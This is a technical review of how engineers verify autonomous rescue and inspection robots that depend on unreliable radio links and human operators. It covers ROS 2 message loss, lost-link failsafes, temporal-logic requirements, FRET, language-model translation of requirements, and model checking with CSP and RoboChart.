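# Verifying autonomous robots that communicate and work alongside humans

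## What has to be verified when a robot depends on a radio link and on people

Autonomous robots choose their own actions to reach a goal that a person has set. Many still depend on people while they work. A search drone streams pictures to a pilot, a tracked vehicle in a burning plant waits for an operator's approval, and a factory arm hands parts to a fitter. If the radio drops out or the person reacts late, the robot may fail at its task or hurt someone even though its software runs exactly as written. Verification must therefore cover the software, the wireless link, the operator, anyone standing nearby and the surroundings. Researchers use methods ranging from mathematical proof to exercises with fire brigades.

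One emergency at a German chemical plant involved nearly all of these parts. After a fire there in November 2024, responders found a shock-sensitive explosive gas in a damaged reactor. Someone had to open a valve beside the reactor to let inert gas in, but moving the valve might have set off an explosion. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from the Field* how their team opened it with a ground robot, which they drove from more than 200 metres away through two radio repeaters on nearby roofs. The crew planned to fly a drone inside to give the operators a second view, but they aborted the flight because the radio signal did not reach far enough into the building. A member of the plant's crisis team helped the operators identify the right reactor and valve. The safety radius kept everyone away from the robot, but in a collapsed house a rescuer or a trapped person might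 be within reach of its arm.

The team drove the robot manually that day, over the manufacturer's low-bandwidth radio. They had a sensor module with software for exploration and navigation, but they removed it because it needed Wi-Fi to reach the operator's station, which they could not set up over that distance in time, and because it was not sealed against corrosive air. Even thorough verification of the navigation software would have made no difference to this mission.

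### Terms

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) informally defines verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Validation checks whether the system and its requirements serve what users need in the real setting. Before the mission, the team at the plant did verification by rehearsing on a similar valve in another building, to see whether the robot could reach 1.5 metres up and about 1 metre across. The robot could do it only by propping itself up on its flippers, at some risk of tipping over, so the plant's locksmith shop made an extension for the arm. The rehearsal could not settle whether those distances were right for a floor strewn with debris, which was a matter of validation.

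Leahy and colleagues also separate autonomy from automation. An assembly-line robot may run without help, but engineers control its surroundings so tightly that they can predict everything it will do. An autonomous robot works in surroundings they cannot control that tightly, so they cannot predict all of its behavior.

How much a robot does by itself varies, often within one mission. In teleoperation, a person controls it directly from a distance, as at the plant. With a human in the loop, the robot needs a person's action or approval to continue. With a human on the loop, it continues without approval while a person supervises and can step in. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) gives a method for specifying where people can intervene when several drones share an emergency mission. The distinction matters most when the link fails, because a robot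 with a human in the loop stalls waiting for an answer, while one with a human on the loop keeps going and nobody can stop it. The operator may also be several people. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (2022), which covers 114 incidents, found that managing a single drone often takes more than one person.

Lost-link behaviour is what the robot does by itself when it has received nothing over the link for a set time. It might stop, land or go back the way it came. *RCAMP* (2017) presents a planner that steers a ground robot to a position where reception is likely to be good. The work was prompted by a deployment after the earthquake at Amatrice in Italy, where crews had to keep moving the wireless access points so the robot could reconnect. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a mine-inspection drone that retraces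 its path and lands after a failure such as signal loss.

Many research robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages. For example, one program can publish camera images on a named channel, and any program that subscribes to the channel receives them, whether it runs on the same computer or on another connected by a wireless link. The current version is ROS 2.

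### What the link adds

According to *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019), the link between a rescue robot and its operator needs to be two-way, continuous, secure, reliable, low in latency (the delay between sending a message and its arrival) and normally fast enough for live video. Such a link is often impossible in buildings and tunnels. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), by a team in an underground contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, names tunnels, shielded rooms and thick reinforced concrete as places where a stable link may be impossible. *Design and Implementation of a Maxi-Sized Mobile Robot (Karo) for Rescue Missions* (2020) describes a robot whose connection was unreliable when it was on the third floor and its operator was on the first. Engineers therefore cannot assume the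 link will have all the required properties, and have to establish what the robot does when each one fails.

A radio link can cause problems well before it fails completely. *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which two laptops exchanged messages of various sizes. Every message arrived over a cable, but a few per cent went missing over Wi-Fi. With one packet in a hundred deliberately dropped, 77 per cent of 33-kilobyte messages arrived but only 9 per cent of 330-kilobyte ones. The network cuts a message into packets of at most 1,500 bytes, and one missing packet spoils the whole message. If each packet arrives with probability *p*, a message of *N* packets arrives with probability *p*^*N*. A 330-kilobyte message makes about 220 packets, and 0.99^220 is roughly 11 per cent, close to the measured figure. Camera images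 and laser scans therefore fail long before short commands do, and an operator may still be able to steer a robot after its camera picture has frozen.

ROS 2 can also resend missing messages, which reduces loss but adds delay. The sender periodically announces which messages it holds, the receiver replies with a list of those it is missing, and the sender resends them. By default, the announcements are three seconds apart, so a single lost packet can delay a message by seconds. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) provides a method ROS 2 had lacked for calculating the distribution of these delays from the packet loss rate. Later messages from the same sender on the same channel are also delayed, because the receiver holds them until the missing message arrives. A new "stop" command may therefore have to wait until a lost "forward" command is resent.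 Order is not preserved across channels, so if the two commands use different channels, the old "forward" can arrive after the "stop" and override it unless the receiving program checks their order.

Lee and colleagues point out that when the link drops, neither the robot's application nor the ROS 2 communication layer detects it. The sender keeps storing new messages, then sends them all in order when the connection returns. The researchers cut the link for ten seconds while sending 30 messages a second. The default store holds 400 messages, enough for all 300 from the outage, and with it reception after reconnection fell as low as 5 messages a second and stayed poor for a long time. Reception recovered quickly when the store was limited to 10 messages. With the default store, an operator who sees the picture return after such an outage may be looking at where the robot was ten seconds earlier.

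These are bench results, and Lee and colleagues used the strictest delivery settings for the resending tests. They also got far better figures by changing three parameters. With one packet in five missing, the tuned version still delivered 256-kilobyte messages at full rate, while the default version never completed the run. Engineers therefore have to verify the robot with its particular communication settings, because the same program can pass or fail depending on them.

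The robot and the operator each act on their own record of events, and no tuning can guarantee that the two records match. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analysed this through the problem of two army divisions that must attack together and can communicate only by unreliable messengers. In a rescue, the operator might send "stop moving, a medic is going in". The robot receives the order and sends a confirmation, but cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived. If the operator confirms the confirmation, the operator cannot tell whether that message arrived, and the same is true for the sender of each further message. The two sides lack common knowledge, which would mean that both know the order got through, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses proved that no exchange of messages produces common knowledge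 when delivery is not guaranteed. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* gives the other half of the argument, that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge of the attack.

No design can therefore guarantee that robot and operator always switch control at the same moment over an unreliable link. Halpern and Moses show that weaker requirements, such as agreement within a bounded time, can be met in many cases. An engineer can also avoid the need for agreement. In the medic example, the robot stays still until a new order arrives, and the medic enters only after receiving the confirmation. If messages are lost, the robot stands idle or the medic waits outside, but nobody gets hit.

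### What people add

Two robots of the same type behave much alike. People do not, and Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, stress that no model of a "typical" human exists. Reaction times differ between people, and fatigue changes them for the same person between morning and evening. How much this matters depends on the robot. One group at the workshop that Farrell and colleagues report on scored several systems by how quickly a person would have to take over on request, and the scores ran from 1 to 5 on a scale that ends at 5. (The group called its scoring subjective.)

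People also make mistakes even when the robot meets every technical requirement. At the chemical plant, the operators saw the reactor through a camera in poor light. If they had told the robot to open the wrong valve and it had done so smoothly, it would still have met its specification.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people grow less cautious as a machine becomes familiar: they cut corners, pass obstacles more closely and give less control input once they trust the autonomy. Displays meant to show a robot's reasoning do not reliably help, since they can create false confidence, according to *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*. This growing trust makes trials hard to interpret, because a study with newcomers may overstate how closely the same people will watch the robot after six months of uneventful work.

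Formal proofs about robots that work with people rely on assumptions about what those people will do. An engineer might prove that a robot stops in time provided that the supervisor presses a button within two seconds. If the supervisor takes three, the proof is still correct, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will stop in time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues see some merit in this approach, because the assumption is at least explicit and designers can plan for cases where it fails.

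### When the safeguard depends on the link

Designers who are unsure of a robot's software often add a person who can stop it. That person's order usually travels by radio.

On 4 July 2019, a 95-kilogram demonstration drone at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England stopped responding to its pilot just over a minute after take-off. A colleague operated the kill switch, a separate radio device for cutting the motors, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights for Gatwick hold, and fell when its battery ran down, landing 40 metres from occupied houses. No one was injured. On paper, the kill switch was independent of the flight controls because it had its own battery and radio frequency. But *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a one-way system in which the aircraft sent nothing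 back, so the crew could not discover a lost connection until they tried to use it. The builders had also wired the relay so that power stayed on unless a signal cut it. The drone therefore kept flying when the radio link was lost, and it had no return-to-home function.

The pilot said that the crew had tested the kill switch successfully before the flight. After the crash, investigators reattached two loose parts, and the switch worked again in repeated tests. None of these tests reproduced the conditions in the air. The investigators also found workmanship so poor that the failure of any one of several wires would have disabled the switch, so radio loss is only one possible explanation.

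The obvious remedy is to make the robot stop whenever messages cease, so that it needs no stop command. The time limit for this is hard to choose. A very short one halts the robot at every brief dropout, while a limit of five seconds lets a vehicle moving at 2 metres a second cover 10 metres with nobody in control. Stopping can also be unsafe, especially for an aircraft. An experimental fixed-wing drone was lost over Salisbury Plain in December 2025, and the AAIB traced the loss to a fault in the navigation module. The operator has since changed the system so that the drone can switch to other navigation sources and the remote pilot gets a clear alert.

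### Kinds of evidence

Kress-Gazit and colleagues rank the available methods by how exhaustively they examine a system, and the more exhaustive methods tend to be less realistic. Proof and model checking, the automatic examination of every behaviour of a mathematical model, cover the whole model but nothing outside it. Related methods calculate the probability of success. Simulation runs the robot's software in an artificial world as often as computing time allows. Runtime monitors observe the real robot, but only during the current run. Experiments with people and field trials involve real people and surroundings, but there are never many of them. The number of possible cases explains why no method is both exhaustive and realistic. If 300 messages can each arrive or go missing, there are 2^300 possible patterns, about 10^90, and no test campaign can cover a noticeable fraction of them. A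 model checker can cover them all if the engineer first reduces them to a few states such as "link up" and "link down", but the result then holds for the robot only as far as that simplification does.

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judged that testing and simulation alone are not enough for autonomous robots. Proof alone is also not enough, because people can't model features of the environment they haven't thought of. Researchers are therefore interested in combining methods. For example, a study of a robot handing table legs to a person used proof, simulation and physical experiments to correct one another.

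### Why disaster response, and how far it carries over

Disaster response is a common test domain partly because robots are needed where it is too dangerous to send a person, as at the chemical plant. It also combines failing radio, operators under pressure and unfamiliar terrain in one task. Two teams never face the same bad link in real disasters, but contests have made some of these conditions repeatable. In one contest, DARPA placed a device between each crew and its robot that degraded communications in a controlled way. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how one team responded by running a separate ROS master, the program that connects the other programs, on the robot, on a field computer and at the operator's station.

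The rescue findings about radio apply best to other settings. A missing packet spoils a large message in a warehouse as it does in a ruin, though a factory can install better coverage in advance. The findings about people apply less well, because rescue operators are trained and responders often clear the area. According to Farrell and colleagues, autonomy has succeeded most clearly in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit the robot's tasks and its encounters with people. Homes are harder because children and pets are around and residents may program new behaviours themselves.

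Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. When a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the spike in requests created a backlog, and that late replies in some cases added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages because few cars sent requests at once, and no test of a single car could have exposed that dependence.

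## Writing requirements that can be checked

Waymo's confirmation rule and most rules for rescue robots can each be written in one English sentence. Before a tool can check such a rule, someone has to translate the sentence into a formula with one exact meaning.

For robots, that formula is usually in temporal logic. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 90 state the required properties in temporal logic and another 21 in a probabilistic version of it. Model checking appears in 130 papers and formal specification alone in only six, which suggests that researchers mostly write formulas as input for a verification tool and seldom study how to write them.

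### From a sentence to a formula

Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". "Always *p*" holds at a given moment if *p* is true then and at every later moment. "Eventually *p*" holds if *p* is true then or at some later moment. Both can carry time limits, which *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts from the moment of evaluation. For example, "eventually[0,2] *p*" means that *p* is true at least once within the next two seconds. Without a time limit, no recording of a robot can refute "eventually *p*", because *p* might become true after the recording ends.

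Take the rule "if the link has been silent for 5 seconds, start returning within 2 seconds". The engineer first replaces its phrases with quantities that have a value at every moment. Let *silence* be the number of seconds since the last message arrived, and let *returning* be true while the robot is on its way back. The condition becomes *silence* ≥ 5 and the response becomes eventually[0,2] *returning*. An arrow for "if … then" joins them, and "always" makes the rule apply throughout the mission:

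`always (silence ≥ 5 → eventually[0,2] returning)`

A tool can check this. In the worst case the robot turns back seven seconds after the last message.

The formula has two flaws that people correct for without noticing when they read the English, but a model checker applies the formula as written. First, an "if … then" is false only when the condition holds and the response fails, so a robot satisfies the rule even if it has a perfect link and turns back as soon as it leaves base. Second, *silence* stays above 5 for the rest of an outage, so a robot that gets home and parks during the outage breaks the rule two seconds later.

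### What the sentence left open

The sentence does not specify whether the robot or the operator measures the silence. Each can time only the messages it receives, so if the link fails in one direction, the operator may see nothing for a minute while the robot still receives every message and carries on. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a manual page for widely used open-source drone software, assigns the timing to the drone. The drone counts the seconds since the last "heartbeat", a short regular message from the ground station, and acts after five by default. The rule stays inactive if no station has ever connected.

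If the robot treats the link as lost only after five seconds without a message, a single message restarts the count. If the station sends a heartbeat every second and the link drops half of them at random, the chance that the last five all went missing is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. The robot will therefore seldom treat the link as lost, even though camera images have practically no chance of arriving. It works better to treat the link as lost when fewer than three of the last five heartbeats arrived. The chance of meeting that condition is 50 per cent on this link, but only about 0.1 per cent on one that drops one heartbeat in twenty. The robot must count only recent heartbeats, because ROS 2 may deliver stored ones after an outage.

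A robot that received "drive forward 50 metres" just before the outage may keep following that order until the rule fires, and may resume it when the link returns. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a plane going back to its previous mode after a short outage, while the ArduPilot page for underwater vehicles describes them staying in failsafe mode. Resuming lets a plane continue its route after a dropout, but beside a rescue team it is dangerous to resume an order that the operator gave before losing sight of the scene. An old order can also change where "return" sends the robot. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes a flaw in open-source autopilots where a command can move the home point into a no-fly zone, which may become apparent only when the drone later flies there.

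Returning to base may be the wrong response to a lost link. A tracked robot backing out of a corridor, for example, may run into the medic who followed it in. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), a drone hovers during a temporary loss of outside services and returns to base only if communication is permanently lost and it can still navigate. If it cannot navigate, it makes an emergency landing. *DesCert* (2022) has a drone that has lost its ground station loiter at a rally point, unless a battery, GPS or boundary problem takes priority. The *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* page in the manual for PX4, another open-source autopilot, describes a pause before most such actions so that the user can override them. The user can do this only if another link still works.

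A revised rule needs new definitions:

- *lost*: fewer than three recent heartbeats have reached the robot in the last five seconds.
- *clear*: the robot detects nobody within three metres of itself or its route home.
- *stale*: the robot is carrying out an order that it received before its latest lost-link return or stop.

It also needs an operator for the past. "Throughout[2] *p*" holds if *p* has been true for the whole of the last two seconds, and "once[2] *p*" if it has been true at some point in them. The rule becomes four lines:

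`always (throughout[2] (lost and clear) → returning or home)`

`always (throughout[0.5] (lost and not clear) → stopped)`

`always (returning → once[2] lost or recalled)`

`always (not stale)`

In a complete outage, *lost* becomes true three seconds after the last heartbeat, so the robot must be on its way back after five seconds instead of seven. If someone steps into its path, it has half a second to stop. The third line prohibits turning back for no reason, and the word "home" in the first line lets a robot park. An aircraft that cannot hover would need a different second line. The rule also depends on what the robot detects, so a robot whose sensors miss the medic can hit the medic while satisfying all four lines.

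### Structured English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) generates temporal logic from requirements written in a restricted English with fixed slots, so engineers don't have to write the formulas by hand. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) lists five slots: scope, condition, component, timing and response. The core of the lost-link rule could read "Upon link_lost Robot shall within 2 seconds satisfy returning". "Upon" refers only to the moment when the condition becomes true, while "whenever" covers every moment it is true, so the choice of word determines whether a parked robot breaks the rule. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes FRET's simulator and diagrams, which help explain each formula, and how its output can be used in monitors for a running robot.

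*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test of this approach on a robot in close contact with people. The team translated 146 requirements, all derived from a hazard analysis, for a robot that helps a person get dressed. Because some requirements contained several obligations and others repeated one another, the translation produced 117 distinct formal requirements. About 70 per cent of these require something to happen either immediately or before something else. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the dressing robot.

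Much of that discussion was about making vague words precise. "Timely" became 5 clock ticks in one rule and 30 seconds in another. "A high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, which allows the robot to miss one possible collision in ten. The expert based these figures on laboratory experience. FRET can show that a figure is missing but cannot supply it. Translation can also lose information. One rule had the robot listen for speech while it was playing audio, and another had it stop the audio when the user spoke, but both became the same formula.

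*FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a study of an aircraft engine controller, likewise found that much of the necessary detail came from conversations rather than existing documents. Published rules can be a better starting point. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes how researchers translated rules of the air, such as the duty to turn right when two aircraft meet head-on, into temporal logic.

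Rules that are reasonable separately can be impossible together. Consider "obey the operator" and "keep away from the rescuer":

`always (ordered_forward → eventually[0,1] moving_forward)`

`always (rescuer_ahead → not moving_forward)`

If the operator orders the robot forward while a rescuer stands in front of it for more than a second, the robot must break one of these rules. Checking each rule separately would not reveal this conflict, so FRET has a realisability check, which looks for sets of requirements that no implementation could satisfy. In the dressing study, one rule required the robot to confirm a command immediately if it was ambiguous or risky. Two others required it, when speech was incomplete or drowned out by noise, to use a channel other than speech before confirming. Chakraborty and colleagues rewrote the first rule and ran the check again, but they do not report the outcome.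 The checker crashed or ran out of time on some groups of requirements, and it ignores probabilities.

In the rescue example, an engineer could require the robot to either move or send a refusal within a second. Another rule must allow refusals only when a rescuer is ahead, because otherwise a robot that refuses everything would meet the requirement.

### Assumptions about people, guarantees by robots

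An engineer cannot program a supervisor, so requirements about people often take the form of a contract, which pairs an assumption about the person with a guarantee by the robot. The assumption might be that the supervisor answers every question within 10 seconds, and the guarantee that the robot resumes or abandons its task within 12. If the supervisor takes 11 seconds, the contract holds whatever the robot does, even if it drives on without permission. The safety rule should therefore stand outside the contract:

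`always (throughout[10] question_pending → stopped)`

A slow supervisor now delays the work but does not put anyone in danger. Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider choosing assumptions an open research problem, because the assumptions must be simple enough to compute with and still capture how people behave.

A requirement that exactly one of robot and operator is in control at every moment would need both to switch at the same instant when control is transferred. Halpern and Moses showed that no design can guarantee this over an unreliable link. The weaker requirement that they are never both in control can be met if the robot gives up control before it sends the offer and the operator's station takes control only on receiving it. If the offer is lost, neither is in control, so another rule has to keep the robot stopped.

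For missions with several drones, engineers must first find out where people might want to intervene. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* provides 17 questions for this, such as what triggers a command and which decisions a drone may make alone. The answers go into a model of roles, decisions and permissions, in which people can supply information, change a permission or issue a command. In one example, a drone tracking a victim in a river runs low on battery and requests a replacement. The other drones choose one among themselves, but the operator may overrule them and assign another. Permissions can also change the usual safety behaviour. In a case that came from discussions with the US Navy, a drone has found someone overboard and no other help is nearby. If its battery runs low, it should land on the water and serve as a beacon instead of flying home.

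The method's diagram of the replacement shows a single course of events with no time limits. It does not specify what happens if the operator's choice arrives after another drone has started tracking. An engineer might add "the first drone keeps tracking until another has taken over", which would conflict with "return when the battery is low" if no replacement came. The method had also received little testing. The researchers applied it to a firefighting mission only in retrospect, using notes from earlier meetings with firefighters, and had not yet built the modelled interactions into their drones.

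Contracts can also let engineers verify the parts of a robot's software separately. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) write a contract for each ROS program or group of related programs. If the inputs meet the contract's assumption, the outputs will eventually meet its guarantee. When each program's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, a valid input to the first program will eventually lead to a valid output from the last. They applied this to a simulated rover inspecting 12 points in a nuclear waste store. The sensor program's guarantee is that it labels each radiation reading green, orange or red, and the decision program's assumption is that it receives one of those labels.

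Even in this careful example, the English and the formulas do not match. The English requirement describes only red radiation as high, but the formal guarantee also requires the rover to return to the exit at orange. One formula assumes a reading of zero or more, while its English explanation has "less than or equal to 0". The guarantee about arriving at a point includes no tolerance. In 47 simulated runs, the rover stopped 21 centimetres from the point on average and 43 centimetres away in the worst run. The researchers accepted the average because they had set the controller's tolerance to 25 centimetres.

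These contracts also have no deadlines, so a program that acts on a stop command an hour late still meets a guarantee to stop eventually. Luckcuck and colleagues leave exact timing to a later stage of development. Their tool turns only the guarantees into runtime monitors, so an assumption about a person could fail without triggering an alarm.

### Language models as translators

Large language models can now help translate requirements into temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from software documents five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt success ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2, and stronger models have appeared since.

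The failures matter for robots because they involved permissions and roles. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17 per cent of attempts got it right. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but did not forbid it otherwise, so a system that always permits it would pass. The first lost-link formula has the same mistake. Under another requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, while everyone else listened. Models often left out one of the two roles, and 27 per cent of attempts succeeded.

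Requirements written in English are sometimes unclear. Fang and colleagues distinguish vague requirements, which lack a value, from ambiguous ones, which have several plausible readings. Their system detects both and asks the user to clarify before translating the requirement into a formula. On two benchmarks, its formulas agreed with the reference formulas on 83 and 85 per cent of sample signals. The best general-purpose models, translating directly, reached 58 and 72 per cent. A specially trained system that asks no questions reached 70 and 74 per cent, so training accounts for part of the gain.

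Their worked example still contains an error. After two questions, the requirement is that one signal should fall for the 30 seconds after another first crosses a threshold. But by the paper's definitions, the 30 seconds in the resulting formula start when the recording starts, regardless of when the crossing happens. A user who answered both questions correctly would still have to read the formula to find the error.

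A robot in a tunnel may be unable to reach a large model. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator for robots with limited computing power and energy. It builds a temporal logic formula by answering a set of questions with fixed possible answers. On three benchmarks, it matched or beat the best language models that can run locally, using up to ten times less time and energy. However, no translator can determine from the word "timely" how long a person with one arm in a sleeve can safely wait.

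### What resists formal statement

Some requirements may have no adequate formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give trust as an example, because a robot must look safe to the person beside it as well as be safe, and looking safe may take a much wider margin. A rehabilitation robot should keep a patient upright without helping so much that the exercise loses its value. Failures also have different effects. A robot that comes too close may briefly annoy someone, while one that drops an object it is carrying with a person may affect how they work together for a long time. Positions and speeds do not capture these differences. A formula that covers only safety can also reward useless behaviour. A car joining a motorway is safest if it waits until no other vehicle is near, which might never happen on a busy road.

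One reply is to formalise something measurable that stands in for the quality. Kress-Gazit and colleagues cite driver-assistance systems that treat staring as a sign of sleepiness, and temporal-logic specifications of how a robot should hand over an object. The other reply is that a formal model at least makes assumptions explicit. The dressing study supports this, since anyone can see the 30-second limit and dispute it. However, the limit is based on one expert's experience, and proving that the robot meets it would not show that the limit is right.

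An engineer can prove, under stated assumptions, that a robot stays 1.5 metres from a rescuer, but tests with rescuers are needed to find out whether they can work at that distance without watching the robot. If they keep glancing over their shoulders, the engineer should change the distance in the requirement.

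## Proofs that cover every modelled behaviour

A model checker determines whether a model of a system meets a requirement written as a formula. The model defines the states the system can be in and the steps between them. The tool starts from the initial state, follows every possible step and looks for a sequence that breaks the requirement. If none exists, the requirement holds for every behaviour in the model, including sequences that testers might not think of.

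### A robot, an operator and a link

Consider again the medic who must not walk into the path of a moving robot. A very small model has three parts. The robot is moving or stopped. The operator is waiting, has ordered a stop or has sent the medic in. The link is up or down and can change at any moment. Together they have 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combined states, and the requirement is:

`always (medic_in → stopped)`

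In a first design, the operator orders the robot to stop and then sends the medic in. The station repeats the order until it arrives, which can happen only while the link is up. A model checker finds a two-step counterexample in which the operator orders the stop and then sends the medic in while the robot is still moving. The link never fails, but the model has no clock, so any amount of time can pass between steps and the order may still be on its way. An engineer thinking only about lost messages could easily miss this.

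Suppose the operator instead sends the medic in only when the robot has stopped and the link is working, so that the robot can confirm it has stopped. The tool now reaches 8 of the 12 states, and the medic is not inside while the robot moves in any of them. The link can fail and recover in infinitely many patterns, but these patterns reach only those 8 states, so a finite search can prove a property for all of them.

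### How the states multiply

Each additional robot with its own link multiplies the number of states by four. Ten robots and one operator have about 3 million combined states. If each robot also counts the seconds since the last message, from 0 to 5, the number rises to about 190 trillion. Researchers call this growth "state explosion". Many of the combinations can never occur, but the tool may still have to explore billions that can.

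*PROSKILL* (2024) reports a robot program whose model had 1.5 billion classes of states and took one processor more than 112 hours to build. Searching the model showed that the main task could overrun its expected time, because one step waits for a valid position with no time limit.

Tools can merge states whose differences do not affect the requirement. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (Ye, Foster and Woodcock, 2023) reports that one checker running on a computer cluster can handle 10^12 merged states, which stand for about 10^20 original ones. Engineers can also reduce the model themselves. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a team that considered only the combinations of failures within the scope of the car industry's safety standard, split the check into segments and limited the length of the sequences.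 These reductions narrow the proof, since a search that stops after 50 steps, for example, cannot find a fault that takes more steps to appear.

Splitting a proof into parts can reduce the computation it needs. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, studied convoys in which a driver leads and the other vehicles follow automatically. They wanted to check the actual program that decides when a vehicle joins or leaves, but their tool for this was too slow for a whole convoy and could not handle time. They therefore checked each vehicle's program alone, allowing any behaviour from its surroundings, and used a second tool to check timing on a simplified model of the whole convoy. This works because no requirement combines the program's reasoning with timing, as "the vehicle believes that it will finish within five seconds" would.

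Another way to reduce the number of states is to describe positions coarsely. The robots in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) move on a grid, and the three working configurations have only about 16,000 to 21,000 states each. The tool proved the requirements for all three, and runs of the ROS 2 software were consistent with these results. But the results apply only if no robot can cross a whole grid cell between two laser scans. A faster robot could pass through a cell without any scan locating it there, so the model would no longer describe its behaviour.

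### A search that must begin within ten minutes

*Verification of a Search-and-Rescue Drone With Humans in the Loop* (Hendry, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) includes people in such a proof. Its example is based on how mountain-rescue teams work in the Brecon Beacons in Wales. A pilot flies the drone or watches it fly itself, and an observer monitors the video and signals when to halt the search.

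The researchers first interviewed 14 professionals who work on robots in industries such as nuclear power, defence and car-making. Some described processes that ignore human behaviour during design, while others had a full procedure for finding every point where a person interacts with the system. The interviewees mentioned 23 tools and 14 important human behaviours, including boredom. Because skills varied so much, the team wanted a notation that human-factors specialists could read, yet exact enough for proof.

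The team started from a task analysis, which breaks the rescue down into tasks, from the first report of a missing person until the person is found, and gives minimum and maximum times. They turned it into sequence diagrams, in which each person and device has a vertical line and arrows between the lines show who sends what to whom, in order from top to bottom. They also added a notation for how long people take. For example, `wait([90, 150])` after the arrow for switching on the handheld controller means that the pilot needs 90 to 150 time units. The diagrams leave human judgements open, so when the pilot checks whether the controls respond, the model includes both possible answers, yes and no.

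A separate model describes the software as state machines in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control programs. One state machine starts the video feed when someone presses "record", provided that the drone and the handhelds are on. RoboChart represents the physical robot only by the events, variables and operations that the software can use. Each diagram has an exact meaning in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a mathematical language in which processes run side by side and interact through shared events. A button press, for example, is an event that the pilot's process and the software's process perform together.

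The proof compares two CSP processes. One combines the software with the people, and the other is the specification, which permits only sequences in which a search begins within 600 seconds of someone switching on the drone. The tool FDR checks whether the specification permits every sequence that the first process can produce. The check succeeded with the 600-second limit but failed with a limit of 300 seconds. In the counterexample, the 300 seconds ran out when the pilot was 74 seconds into testing the controls. A team that wanted to start searching sooner could look at that step first.

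This comparison checks only for forbidden sequences. If a faulty model jams before the deadline, so that not even time can pass, it produces none and so satisfies the specification. Engineers have to rule out such jams with a separate check.

The result also holds only if people stay within their maximum times. Estimating how often a pilot with cold hands would exceed a maximum time requires a probabilistic model. For a start-up procedure with few branches, adding up the maximum times on paper would probably give the same answer. The tool becomes more useful when several people and programs act at once and their steps can interleave in many ways.

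Errors can also enter during translation. The researchers generated the CSP for the software automatically but wrote the CSP for the sequence diagrams by hand. A mistake in the handwritten CSP would mean that the proof applied to a different procedure from the one in the diagrams. Engineers can catch mistakes by stepping through a model. Ye and colleagues built a program that lets an engineer choose what happens next in a RoboChart model and watch the response. Using it exposed several issues in one model.

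Hendry and colleagues' rescue model does not include the radio link. It treats the drone and both handhelds as a single platform, and messages arrive at once unless the diagram includes a wait. An engineer could use waits to represent a slow link, but the pilot's command to start the search would still always get through. If the model allowed the link to drop messages without limit, the ten-minute requirement would be false, because in one possible behaviour no command ever arrives.

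### A link that loses messages

To include the radio, an engineer can put another process between the handheld and the drone. In CSP, a link that may lose any message takes one line:

`LINK = send?m → ((deliver!m → LINK) ⊓ LINK)`

The link accepts a message *m*, either delivers or loses it, and then starts again. The symbol ⊓ means that neither the sender nor the receiver can influence this choice, so the tool must examine both options every time. These choices can produce many patterns of loss, but the link is always either ready to accept a message or holding one, and the tool needs to explore only the states that those patterns lead to.

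Modelling message delay adds states, because the model must track several messages in transit and how long each has been travelling. *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with TLA and Information Leakage Control* (2024) reports a model in which two sensors send messages that may arrive up to two time steps late. The model had 13.5 million states, and a single baseline check took about 15 hours. The number of states also depends on details of how the model is written. When the researchers split one step into two, the number unexpectedly fell from 12 million to 1 million.

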